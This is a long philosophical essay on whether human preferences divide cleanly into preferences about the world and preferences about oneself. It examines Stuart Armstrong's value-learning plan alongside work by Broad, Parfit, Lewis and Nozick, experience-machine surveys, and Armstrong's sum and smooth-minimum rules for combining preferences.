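# Do human preferences divide cleanly into preferences about the world and preferences about oneself?

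## What is the proposed split, and what would make it clean?

A preference is an attitude that ranks one possible situation above another. "Desire" usually describes this attitude when only one situation is in view, but here the two words mean the same thing. Some preferences seem to be about the world. For example, a woman might want malaria to disappear, regardless of who gets rid of it. Others seem to be about the person who has them. If the same woman wants to speak Portuguese, other people speaking it doesn't satisfy her preference.

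Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, distinguished "world preferences" from "identity preferences" in a 2019 plan for teaching an AI system what a person wants. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have drawn similar distinctions for their own purposes, so two broader terms are useful. A world-directed preference is a preference that things be a certain way, whatever the holder's own part in them. A self-directed preference is about what its holder is, does or undergoes, and Armstrong's identity preferences are the main example.

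Clear cases of preferences about the world and of preferences about oneself are easy to find, but it is much less obvious that every preference is one or the other.

### Preferences, utility functions and value learning

Economists have not always meant the same thing by "preference", which can refer to just a pattern in people's choices or to a mental evaluation that people have before they act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen still used the mental sense in 1934, although they wanted to rid economics of measurable pleasure. The present question needs the mental sense because the same choice can come from a preference about the world or one about oneself. Someone who gives £50 to a flood appeal makes the same payment whether she wants the victims to eat or wants to be a person who gives.

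A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. People use the phrase loosely. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* contrasts using it for what somebody ultimately cares about with using it for something as narrow as the demand for widgets. Armstrong is looking for a utility function in the first sense. Not every set of preferences has one. If a diner prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and mousse to maple pie, no numbers fit, because mousse would need a higher number than itself.

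A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how much weight to give them. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has one.

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their choices, statements or judgements. Companies that train chatbots already commonly do a crude version of this. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred answers. This method borrows from philosophy, economics, control theory and machine learning, and the RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out that each field brought its own idea of what a preference is. Other researchers try to learn what individual users prefer. *PREDICT*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, starts from the finding that language models can infer preferences from a user's interactions but often infer broad,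 generic ones.

Some critics think that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) attacks what it calls the "preferentist" approach, arguing in part that a bare ranking loses the meaning of the values behind it and that some values may not be comparable on one scale. If that is right, even a perfect sorting of preferences would leave a lot out. But Armstrong's plan is about preferences, and it is more explicit than most about what they are and where each one should go.

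### How Armstrong's plan works

The plan starts from a negative result, which Armstrong described in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). An observer who sees only what people do cannot work out both what they want and how rational they are. Suppose a man eats a slice of cake. He may want cake and be acting rationally, or he may want to be thin and be acting irrationally. Watching him eat a second slice does not settle which, so the observer has to add an assumption that does not come from the man's behavior.

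Armstrong assumes that preferences exist in people's mental models, the small pictures of a situation that they form when they judge one thing better than another. He calls these judgements partial preferences. His example in the interview is a woman going to the cinema who would like a friend to come. Her model contains the film, herself, and the friend's presence or absence, and almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting her judgement. In *Simple and composite partial preferences* he adds the examples "that was embarrassing" and judging one painting better than another.

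*Toy model piece #4* gives a more exact version. It describes a possible world as a pair (*x*, *z*), where *x* is the part the person is thinking about and *z* is everything else. A partial preference for *x* over *y* ranks (*x*, *z*) above (*y*, *z*) whatever *z* is, as long as *z* is the same in both worlds. Armstrong illustrates this with a chocolate ice cream and a kick in the groin.

Nobody has more than a few such models in mind at any moment. Armstrong would use "one-step hypotheticals" to find the others. These are brief questions, real or imagined, that prompt a person to picture a situation and judge it. They have to be brief because a long question can create the preference it was meant to find. Even a short question can fail to elicit a simple judgment. He imagines asking whether ten firefighters should go into the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10 per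 cent chance that all of them die. Most people will reason through several pictures to answer that, and Armstrong wants to keep such composite answers apart from the simple ones.

Armstrong then sorts preferences into basic preferences about the world, identity preferences, meta-preferences, and preferences about how the procedure should run. He uses machine learning to group similar preferences and extend each group to situations the person has never considered. To make preferences comparable, he puts them on a common scale, with the best possible outcome at one and the average outcome at zero, and weights each by how strongly the person feels it. By default, he adds world preferences together and combines identity preferences so that none falls too low. Meta-preferences can then change the weights. For example, if someone wants both to be thin and to eat the cake in front of her, but also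 wants her long-term wishes to count for more, her wish to be thin gets more weight.

The plan produces one utility function for one person at one time. Armstrong has no special fondness for utility functions, but he thinks people with circular preferences will eventually notice the circle and break it at a point that depends on which option they happened to meet first. He would rather settle the matter deliberately. He labelled the plan version 0.9 and gave it a 10 per cent chance of working, or a little more, though he was 95 per cent confident that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

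The finished function has to cover states of the person as well as states of the world, since people want things like being satisfied with life or being an honourable friend. But a person is part of the world, and a complete description of a world already includes everything she is and does, so the mathematics doesn't separate the two. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. Armstrong gives it a stand-in for an identity preference, which is to achieve at least as much as a second robot in the same room, and remarks that such preferences are "of the same type as standard preferences", only more complex to define. So if there is a line between the two kinds of preference, it has to come from what the preferences are about.

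### Black holes, and doing it one's own way

Armstrong's best illustration uses three preferences about black holes. He wants to understand how they work, he wants some humans to understand them, and if one were conveniently close, he would want people to be able to get energy out of it.

These wishes are satisfied under different conditions. If a team in Kyoto works out the physics and Armstrong never follows it, his wish that some humans understand has come true, but his wish to understand has not. The reverse cannot happen, because Armstrong is human. His wish for energy is instrumental, meaning that he wants it for what it brings, so a working machine that nobody understands would satisfy it. All three wishes have the same topic, so telling which kind each one is requires asking what would satisfy it.

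Self-directed preferences are often more ordinary than this. In *Mysteries, identity, and preferences over non-rewards*, Armstrong notes that he would rather not know the killer at the start of a murder mystery, and that few people re-watch old matches whose result they know. He does not think everything he wants reduces to pleasure. But he adds that even if people wanted only the pleasure of finding out, anyone trying to give a mystery fan the most enjoyment would still have to control what the fan knows. Either way, part of what the fan wants is a particular state of her own mind.

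Other preferences are about how a result comes about. Armstrong likes to win games, particularly by an ingenious new strategy. When his group solves a problem, he would prefer the solution to be his own, or a small tweak to it. He wants to understand a piece of mathematics himself even when he fully trusts that it is correct, and he still sometimes avoids the cracks in the pavement. He calls these preferences "gratifications" and provisionally defines them as preferences over the details of a process, rather than its outcome, from which a person gets some value. They mix a little enjoyment with a concern for exactly where the enjoyment comes from. People will give up some efficiency, and even some pleasure, for gratifications, and Armstrong takes this as evidence that they don't reduce to either.

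Armstrong places nearly all gratifications among the identity preferences, since people usually value these processes because they take part in them. But he admits that the fit is imperfect, giving the example that someone who values taking part in a ritual may also care about what the other participants do. If a family sings before dinner, the daughter may want to sing and want the others to sing too. It would be odd to say that she has two separate wishes, one about herself and one about the noise in the room, because she wants them to sing together. Armstrong does not pursue the point, but it is the first sign that two categories may not be enough.

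### Self-directed does not mean selfish

A preference about oneself can be unselfish. Whether a preference is self-directed depends on its object, which is the state of affairs the person wants. Selfishness depends instead on the preference's target, the person for whose sake she wants it.

| | For the holder's own sake | For someone else's sake |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-directed** | Wanting to be rich, so as to live in comfort | Wanting to become a more patient father, so that one's children are less afraid |
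| **World-directed** | A landlord wanting the city to build a station near his flats, so that rents rise | Wanting malaria to disappear, so that other people stop dying of it |

The impatient father wants to change himself, and another father's patience would not satisfy him, yet he wants the change for his children's sake. Armstrong's examples of identity preferences include being generous and reading interesting books, and only the second sounds like self-interest.

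The landlord is a weaker example. He would lose interest in the station if it didn't raise rents, so his underlying wish is to be richer, which is self-directed. It is hard to think of a selfish preference about the world that someone could hold for its own sake. Selfish preferences tend to be self-directed when traced to the underlying wish, which may be why the two distinctions get confused. But self-directed preferences need not be selfish, as the father shows.

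### Why divide preferences here?

Armstrong mentions dividing preferences by target into altruistic, selfish and anti-altruistic (wanting others to be harmed), but he does not use this division. He does suggest removing anti-altruistic preferences before combining different people's utility functions. He also does not separate moral preferences from the rest. Someone who cares about that distinction can introduce it through her own meta-preferences.

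Armstrong wanted to build in as little as possible by hand and let the procedure learn the remaining distinctions from the person. He built in the distinction between world and identity preferences because he thought it crucial to get right, and he even wanted to err towards drawing it more sharply than people do. He worried that people could lose something of themselves while everything else they asked for came true. He cites a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people hand over one mental task after another to automated systems until nothing of them remains. If a machine does the tasks well, world-directed preferences alone give it little reason to prevent this.

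Still, he calls the division only "somewhat useful" and accepts that a different one might replace it. His ideal, in *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, is to copy how people actually trade their preferences off against each other, without deciding the trade-offs in advance. The split is therefore best seen as a precaution for learners that can't do this perfectly, since a learner that could would not need it.

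*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) objects to precautions of this sort by comparing them to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand, only for bigger models with more computing power and hardly any hand-made parts to outperform them. Hand-made categories of preference may be replaced in the same way. When his interviewer raised a similar worry, Armstrong answered that in image recognition one can detect a bad design by checking the output against the right label. Nobody has the right label for a person's values, so one cannot tell from data alone whether a learner has simplified them too much. He therefore adds some constraints by hand to rule out disasters.

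This seems a fair answer to the objection as it stands. But if we cannot tell from data that a design is bad, a learner cannot use data to correct a bad division of preferences either. Whoever builds in the division therefore has to check it against people's actual preferences beforehand.

### Four tests for a clean split

A clean split must put every preference in exactly one kind, keep it there however it is worded, and predict something about how preferences behave.

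Armstrong wrote that he would like to fit all human preferences and meta-preferences into one kind or the other. In *A theory of human values*, he proposes to turn "odd" cases, such as preferences about what to believe, into preferences about the kind of person one wants to be. The split needs to cover every preference because a learner with only these two categories would have to drop or misclassify any preference that fits neither. One possible example comes from Armstrong himself, who expects people to reject any machine-made summary of their values, whatever it contains, just because a machine made it and gave it to them. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he called this a perfectly fine meta-preference and said that he had no way of capturing it within the system.

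Exclusiveness matters because Armstrong treats the two kinds differently. If a preference belongs to both, a learner has two rules for it and no reason to pick either. Some mixed preferences are really bundles of pure ones, as with the black holes. But a preference should count as a bundle only if the person would still want each part if the other were out of reach. Without that condition, any division could be defended by splitting up the preferences that don't fit it. Armstrong would presumably still want to understand black holes if everyone else had lost the ability to. It is less clear that the daughter would still want to sing at an empty table.

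English makes it easy to reword a preference about the world so that it sounds like one about oneself, and vice versa. "I want malaria to disappear" becomes "I want to live in a world without malaria", which sounds like a wish about one's own life. "I want to speak Portuguese" becomes "I want the world to contain one more Portuguese speaker, namely me". But some rewordings change the preference. "I want to feed the hungry" and "I want the hungry to have food" are different preferences, since a stranger who delivered food could satisfy the second without satisfying the first. So the test should apply only where two sentences describe the same preference, which requires at least that they come true in exactly the same situations. In his robot example, Armstrong lets the answers vary with the phrasing of the question and assumes that machine learning will treat the variation as noise and average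 it out. That is reasonable for the strength of a preference but won't work for its kind, because there is no average of "about me" and "about the world".

A division could meet all of these conditions and still be useless. Sorting preferences by whether the holder formed them on an odd or an even day of the month would give each preference exactly one place, and rewording it would change nothing, but nobody would learn anything from the result. A useful split has to tell us something further, such as which preferences people will trade away or how they react when one goes entirely unmet. Armstrong does make a prediction of this kind, that identity preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world. But in *A theory of human values* he also writes that "the real distinction" lies in how people prefer to combine their preferences. That threatens to make the prediction empty, because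 if identity preferences are defined by how people combine them, finding that people combine them that way is not a discovery. Testing the prediction requires sorting preferences by what they are about before looking at how people trade them off.

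## When is a preference about oneself?

Sorting preferences by what they are about requires a criterion. Philosophers have proposed several, usually for other purposes, such as finding out whether everyone is selfish or which desires improve a person's life when fulfilled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), it is controversial what makes a desire self-regarding, although the desire for one's own pleasure clearly qualifies, unlike the desire for other people's welfare.

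The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose a nervous man wants to feel calm and also to be brave. A doctor wants to do her duty in an epidemic, knowing she may die. A teacher wants his colleagues to respect him. A father wants his daughter to win an award, and a traveller wants a sick stranger to recover. All of these wishes except the traveller's seem to involve the person who holds them, but in different ways.

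### What could someone want if nothing else existed?

To test psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately aim only at their own good, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad asked in *Egoism as a Theory of Human Motives* (1950) which desires a person could have if nothing else had ever existed. The fact that people always do what they most want doesn't establish egoism, because a person's desire need not be about that person. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others does what he most wants, and so does one who pushes somebody else onto it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, we ordinarily think that only the one who pushes is selfish.

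Broad's solitary person could want to go on living, to have pleasant experiences, to be a certain kind of person and to respect himself. Broad called such desires self-confined. The nervous man's two wishes are both self-confined, because someone who had always been alone could still be afraid of pain or death.

A person can want power over others, or want them to notice, love or fear him, only if he believes that other people exist. Broad therefore counted these desires, including the teacher's wish for respect, as self-centred but not self-confined. Wanting to speak Portuguese is not self-confined either, because Broad's solitary person would have no Portuguese to speak. This is surprising, since it seemed as clear a preference about oneself as any.

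The father's wish is about his daughter, but he has it because she is his. Broad called such desires other-regarding but self-referential. The relation may be family, friendship or belonging to the same school, and it affects how much people care even when they want only somebody else's good. Other desires are other-regarding without self-reference. Broad's example was a person who goes to work among lepers, knowing he will probably catch the disease. The traveller's wish is a milder case, and Ronald Dworkin would call it an external preference because it is about what somebody else gets.

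Broad rejected psychological egoism. The narrowest version, which allows only self-confined desires, is false because people plainly have other desires. Parents' wishes for their children are counterexamples to a version that allows only self-centred desires. The person who nurses lepers counts against the weaker claim that every desire contains some reference to the self. Broad also used the case of a man who makes a will although he will not be alive to enjoy the result.

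Self-confined and self-centred desires are distinguished by what the person wants, and self-referential desires by why he wants it. The father might not care about the award if he had no tie to the girl, but he wants her to win, and her winning need not involve him. The doctor's wish is hard to classify because it is unclear what she wants. If she would be just as content for a colleague to treat the patients, her wish is about them, but if she wants to do her own part, it is self-centred in Broad's sense.

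### The scope problem

Other philosophers needed a criterion because of the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, which holds that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it. But people desire many things that have no bearing on their own lives. In the best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowing. The theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

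The problem remains even if the traveller learns of the cure. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, sets the meeting on a train and adds that the traveller would not seem any better off if he had kept hoping for years and then heard the news. The theory counts too many desires towards well-being, which philosophers call the scope problem.

In 1980, Mark Overvold proposed that a desire bears on my welfare only if what I want could not possibly happen unless I existed at the time. This criterion excludes the traveller's wish for the stranger to recover, because the stranger could recover after the traveller's death. It allows the nervous man's wishes to be calm and brave, because he must exist to be either.

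The doctor is a problem for Overvold's criterion. She cannot do her duty without existing, so under the criterion doing it counts towards her own welfare, even if it ruins her health. Barrett thinks this refutes the criterion, and it does if the criterion is supposed to identify what is good for someone. But the criterion seems to give the right answer about which preferences are *about* someone, because the doctor's preference that she do her duty is about herself. Her sacrifice is an objection to this use of the criterion only if satisfying a preference about oneself is always good for oneself.

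Other objections apply on either reading. Von Kriegstein (2018, *Scales for Scope*) notes that the criterion excludes an author's wish that people appreciate her books, because they could do so after her death. It also excludes the teacher's wish for respect, for the same reason. One could divide the author's wish into a wish for readers in her lifetime and a wish for readers afterwards, and she might well want either without the other. Von Kriegstein finds this artificial, and points out that with this division Overvold would have to treat her wish for later readers just like a wish that the number of years between her death and the end of Western civilisation be even.

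The criterion also counts too many preferences as being about oneself. Someone who wants to live in a universe with an even number of stars wants something that cannot happen unless she exists, but her wish is hardly about her life. The philosopher Krister Bykvist traced the problem to Cambridge properties, which a thing can gain or lose without itself changing. When a distant star explodes, the person stops living in a universe with an even number of stars, though she has not changed.

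Requiring some real change in the person would rule out a teacher's desire for a colleague's respect, since the colleague could lose that respect without ever showing it, and nothing would have happened to the teacher. Yet wanting respect seems to be about oneself in a way that wanting an even number of stars is not. Von Kriegstein knew of no criterion based on the objects of desires that avoided being too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

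Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, accepts the consequence that the others try to avoid. He wants people in the 29th century to flourish and Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue, and holds that it is good for him if these desires are satisfied. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, gives a more persuasive example. If a fan's dearest wish is for his team to win, its winning is surely good for him, even though the wish isn't about him or his life.

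If Heathwood is right about the fan, satisfying a preference can benefit a person even when the preference is not about him. But the doctor's preference is about herself, and satisfying it may be very bad for her. So we cannot determine whether a preference is about its holder by asking whether satisfying it would benefit him.

### For whose sake?

Two people can want the same thing for themselves and gain very different amounts from it. Von Kriegstein discusses Dale Dorsey's example of wanting to spend one's life travelling to the world's poorest villages to help vaccinate children. For one person, this may be the goal on which the success of her life depends, while another sees it as a sacrifice she ought to make. Bykvist's view suggests the reply that one of them may want to take part while the other just wants the children vaccinated. That may be true of some pairs, but both people could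 insist on going themselves.

Barrett explains cases like this by revising the usual account of desire's structure. Philosophers commonly treat desire as a three-place relation, D(*A*, *x*, *s*), in which an agent *A* desires with strength *s* that *x* be the case. Barrett adds a fourth place for the target *t*, giving D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*).

He imagines a woman who accuses her father of wanting her to win a prestigious award for his sake and not for hers. Whether or not she is right, the agent is the father, the object is her winning, and the wish may be equally strong. The two cases differ only in the target, the person for whose sake he wants her to win. Some desires have more than one target. If two partners will share the credit for a project, one may want it to succeed mostly for her own sake and a little for his. Other desires may have no target, such as a wish that there be beauty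 in the world.

A sceptic could say that the father wants the award as a means to something else, perhaps to bask in his daughter's success or to have her enjoy it. Barrett replies with a case that need not involve a further desire. If a friend's child is in danger, one may want the child to be safe, and not as a means to anything, yet still want it for the child's sake, for the friend's, or for nobody's in particular.

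This gives him a short answer to the scope problem. Something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake, and not as a means to something else. The traveller presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit the traveller. The doctor can do what she most wants and still make a sacrifice, if she does it for her patients. As Heathwood notes, Henry Sidgwick had already limited the theory to what someone desires "for himself". Barrett adds the idea that this "for" is a basic part of the desire.

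Before Barrett's paper, Von Kriegstein objected to a similar proposal by Wayne Sumner on the grounds that parents benefit when their children prosper, even if they want this only for the children's sake. Barrett thinks people in close relationships come to want such things for their own sake as well as the other person's. That must often be true, but it does not account for a parent whose wish is entirely unselfish.

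A traveller might also want the stranger to recover for the traveller's own sake. Barrett thinks that once we explain how anyone could come to want this, perhaps through a sudden sense of kinship, it no longer seems odd that the recovery benefits the traveller. Without an explanation, it is just another bizarre wish, like wanting exactly 92 friends, and desire theories already need some way of dealing with those.

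The most serious objection to Barrett's account is that it is circular. If wanting something for my own sake just means wanting something that is good for me, he has explained what is good for me in terms of itself. Barrett replies that whose sake a person wants something for is a fact about that person's psychology. I can want something for your sake that does you no good, so wanting something for your sake can't be the same as wanting something that is good for you.

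A critic might then say that wanting something for your sake means wanting it *while thinking* that it is good for you. Barrett doubts that even this would be circular, because it explains what is good for people through their thoughts about what is good. He compares it to the theory that an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong, which has many faults but is not circular. He also thinks the critic's analysis is false, because a parent may tell a grown-up son who is thriving on a life of debauchery that she wants him to be a good person for his own sake, even if being good makes him worse off.

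The example is convincing, but if the mother can want something for her son's sake while expecting it to make him worse off, we cannot find the target of a desire by asking whom the person expects to benefit. Barrett thinks that the target is probably basic and needs no further explanation, so he offers no other test. The father and daughter could go on arguing about his motives indefinitely. Even settling the matter would not tell them what his wish is about, because, as Barrett says, it is equally about the daughter either way.

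### Preferences that need the word "I"

If the object of a preference determines what it is about, we still have to say when the holder is part of the object. A preference can concern someone who happens to be its holder without being a preference about oneself. Suppose a novelist loses her memory, reads one of her own books without recognising it, and wants its author to win a prize. She is the author, but she would have the same wish if somebody else had written the book. When she learns that she wrote it, she may form a new wish, that *she* win, which she cannot express without "I" or "me".

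In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis called attitudes about oneself *de se*. He argued for treating them separately with a story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about what their world is like, but Lewis thought that each might still not know which god he was. If so, they have something to learn beyond what the world is like. Lewis therefore held that the object of a *de se* attitude is a property that the person ascribes to herself. A woman who wants to speak Portuguese, for example, wants to have the property of speaking it.

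This matters for Armstrong's plan, which ranks whole worlds, because on Lewis's view even a complete description of a world leaves out which person in it one is. This is usually easy to fix, since a function built for one known person can use her name in place of "I". The substitution fails in unusual cases like the novelist's, where using her name would turn her generous wish for an unknown author into a wish for herself.

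Asking whether a preference needs an "I" also helps with the problem of rewording. A woman who wants malaria gone whether or not she lives to see it can leave herself out of the wish without changing it. But if she wants to learn Portuguese and rewords this as a wish for one more Portuguese speaker, leaving herself out changes the wish, because any new speaker would then satisfy it.

In *Egoism and Altruism* (1973), Bernard Williams distinguished "I-desires", whose content needs an "I", from selfish desires. The doctor's wish to do her duty is an I-desire, but it is not selfish. Wanting to be the one who helps can also be less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who gets satisfaction from helping because it fulfills a desire for power.

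Some preferences that must be stated with an "I" are not about the holder in any ordinary sense. One is the preference of the woman who wants to live among an even number of stars. The father's preference may be another. Suppose he learns that the hospital sent him home with the wrong baby. He can state his wish without mentioning himself if he still wants the girl he raised to win, but not if he wants *his daughter* to win, whoever she turns out to be. In the second case, one could say that he wants to be the father of a winner, but he can gain or lose that property while asleep, just as he can with the property of living among an even number of stars.

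### Preferences about oneself and preferences about experience

A simpler definition is that preferences about oneself are preferences about one's own experiences. The nervous man's wish to feel calm would then be about himself, and a wish for anything outside his mind would be about the world. The best-known argument against this definition comes from a thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). People float in a tank with electrodes on their brains while they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose their experiences for the next two years from a large library, and once inside the tank they do not know they are in it.

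Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that human beings have not made. The machine could satisfy the nervous man's wish to feel brave but not his wish to be brave, although both wishes are self-confined in Broad's sense.

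Nozick then adds a transformation machine, which turns people into the sort of person they would like to be, and a result machine, which brings about any result they would have produced in the world. If people still refuse to use the machines, they must want something besides pleasant experiences, a good character and good results. Nozick suggests that they want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality. That wish is partly about the person and partly about the world, and probably no one would want one part without the other.

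To test whether people would refuse the machine, Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's story to 79 first-year students, and 66 chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine ignored some part of the story, such as by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. A preference based on those responsibilities is not about one's own experiences, and it may not be about oneself either.

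A more general worry is that people may choose reality because it is the life they already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by telling people that they had been in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay when the alternative was life in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when it was life as a millionaire in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent who chose to leave in the prison version (3 people out of 24), and does not mention the prison.

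Weijers tried to remove the influence of familiarity. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. When Weijers asked what Boris should do for his own good, 54.5 per cent of people chose the machine. But Boris's life in the machine was far more enjoyable, so someone who valued both pleasure and reality could have chosen it for the extra pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 out of 81 people chose reality.

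The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh. When Rowland asked people to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and people who did not care should have split about evenly. A better reason for caution is that Boris lost nothing if people chose reality, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters might choose it in case something else does too. Rowland's survey therefore shows which way people lean, but not how much happiness they would give up for reality. Rowland also asked what is good for Boris, which may differ from what people would want for themselves.

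Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would use the experience machine, but 53 per cent would take an "experience pill" that changes how they feel without changing what they perceive. People who take the pill still live among real things and people. The difference suggests that many of those who refuse the machine mind losing touch with the world more than they mind artificial pleasure.

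De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that a bias towards the status quo and a dislike of risk may explain why people refuse. *Experience machine experiments* set out to investigate Basil Smith's explanation, which is that people want to keep their existing relationships. If either explanation is right, the refusals are weak evidence that people value reality as such. But someone who turns down a more pleasant life to keep the one she has, or to stay with her husband, still wants something other than pleasant experiences. Only the dislike of risk fits the simpler view well, since she may be afraid that the new life will feel worse.

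Nozick's argument does not depend on a majority. If even a few people want to be brave and not just to feel brave, some preferences about oneself are not about experience. The same goes for the teacher. Lukas retells Thomas Nagel's story of a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they all despise him. He has every experience that respect would bring, but he does not have what he wanted.

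### How many distinctions are there?

Preferences "about oneself" can differ in at least six ways. Amartya Sen similarly drew several distinctions within the economist's idea of self-interest. Each question below separates two preferences that both concern the person who holds them in some way.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the holder want to be, do or undergo something? | The doctor's wish to do her duty | The father's wish, for his own sake, that his daughter win |
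| Could the holder want it if nothing else had ever existed? | The nervous man's wish to be brave | The teacher's wish for respect |
| Does the holder want it because of someone's relation to him? | The father's wish that his daughter win | A wish, for one's own sake, that an unconnected stranger recover |
| Does the holder want it for his or her own sake? | The nervous man's wish to feel calm | The doctor's wish to do her duty for her patients |
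| Does stating the preference require an "I"? | The novelist's wish to win the prize herself | Her earlier wish that the unknown author win |
| Is it about the holder's experiences? | The nervous man's wish to feel calm | His wish to be brave |

A preference is self-directed if it is about what the holder wants to be, do or undergo and, as Lewis points out, she wants it of herself as "I". The wishes to be calm, to be brave and to do one's duty are therefore self-directed, whoever they are meant to benefit. The traveller's wish is world-directed. So is the father's if he simply wants the girl to win, even though he would not have the wish if she were a stranger. The teacher's wish is harder to classify. It is self-directed if having other people's respect counts as something one undergoes, but anyone who says this has to explain why living among an even number of stars does not count too.

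## Do the two kinds trade off differently?

Armstrong predicts that people trade preferences about the world against each other more freely than preferences about who they are. He wants to reduce both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and he wouldn't mind putting all his effort into whichever he could do more about. He also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, but he would object to giving up either one entirely, however much he had of the other.

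### A sum and a smooth minimum

Armstrong gives a formula for each case. Suppose *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how far two preferences are satisfied, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights for how much each matters. He combines preferences about the world by adding them up:

λ₁*U*₁ + λ₂*U*₂

For identity preferences he uses a smooth minimum, in which the least satisfied preference counts most:

λ₁*w*₁*U*₁ + λ₂*w*₂*U*₂

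The extra terms are *w*₁ = e^(−*U*₁) / (e^(−*U*₁) + e^(−*U*₂)) and *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁, where e is about 2.718. Since *w*₁ shrinks as *U*₁ grows, a preference counts for less in the total as it gets further ahead of the other.

Suppose a man has ten free hours. He spends *x* of them on generosity, visiting a housebound neighbour, and the other 10 − *x* reading, and every hour adds one unit of satisfaction. If generosity has a weight of 1.1 and reading a weight of 1, the weighted sum is 1.1*x* + (10 − *x*), or 10 + 0.1*x*. This is highest when *x* is 10, so he spends all his time visiting. If the weights were reversed, he would spend it all reading.

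With equal weights, the smooth minimum is 5 if he divides the time evenly. If he spends eight hours visiting and two reading, the reading almost entirely determines the result, which is about 2.0. If he spends all ten hours visiting, the result is almost 0. Raising the weight of generosity to 1.1 moves the best division by only about six minutes.

A smooth minimum requires more information than a sum. We can add up the man's hours if we know only how much each one gains him, but we can't tell which of the two preferences is less satisfied without a zero point for each. Armstrong acknowledges this and suggests looking at what the person takes to be the status quo.

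His formula also has a flaw, because an improvement in one thing can lower the overall score. With two units of reading and three of generosity, the man scores about 2.27. If his generosity then rises to eight units while his reading stays the same, his score falls to 2.01. Other smooth minimums, such as −ln(e^(−*U*₁) + e^(−*U*₂)), don't have this problem, so the flaw is not a serious objection to the idea.

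### Why a balanced choice proves little

If the man divides his time evenly, he may still be adding his satisfactions from the two activities. The first hour with a book is probably worth more to him than the tenth. Suppose his satisfaction from each activity grows with the square root of the hours he spends on it. The plain sum √*x* + √(10 − *x*) then also peaks at the even split.

| Hours visiting and reading | Sum with weights 1.1 and 1 | Equal-weight smooth minimum | Sum of square roots |
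|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10.5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 and 2 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 10 and 0 | 11 | almost 0 | 3.16 |

Armstrong seems to rely on diminishing returns of this kind. He writes in his research plan that a compromise between contradictory preferences will appear naturally from their weighted sum. That happens if each further hour is worth less than the one before, but not if every hour is worth the same.

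One way to tell the rules apart is to see how the man responds when one activity becomes more productive. Suppose a new bus route lets him do twice as much for his neighbour in an hour. If he adds up square roots, he will visit for about 6.7 hours instead of 5. If he uses the smooth minimum, he will cut his visiting to about 3.4 hours, because he can now do enough for his neighbour in less time and needs the rest for reading.

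This test isn't perfect, since a sum with very steeply diminishing returns would also lead him to cut his visits. A better test is a choice between two holidays that each depend on a coin toss. On the first, heads gives him ten hours of each activity and tails gives him neither. On the second, heads gives him ten hours of visiting and no reading, and tails gives him the reverse. On both holidays, he has an even chance of ten hours of visiting and an even chance of ten hours of reading, so any sum rates them equally on average, however fast returns diminish. The smooth minimum averages 5 for the first holiday and almost 0 for the second. Someone who combined preferences in this way would therefore much rather risk having neither activity than be sure of having only one. That seems strange, and many people would presumably choose the second holiday.

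### Is adding right for preferences about the world?

Armstrong's two examples differ in scale as well as subject. Nobody can do his reading for him, but if he stops working on poverty, other people carry on and the total effort barely changes. He can therefore put everything into preventing extinction even if he would hate a world where nobody fought poverty. To test the sum fairly, we would have to imagine him in charge of all the world's money and ask whether he would still be content to spend none of it on the poor.

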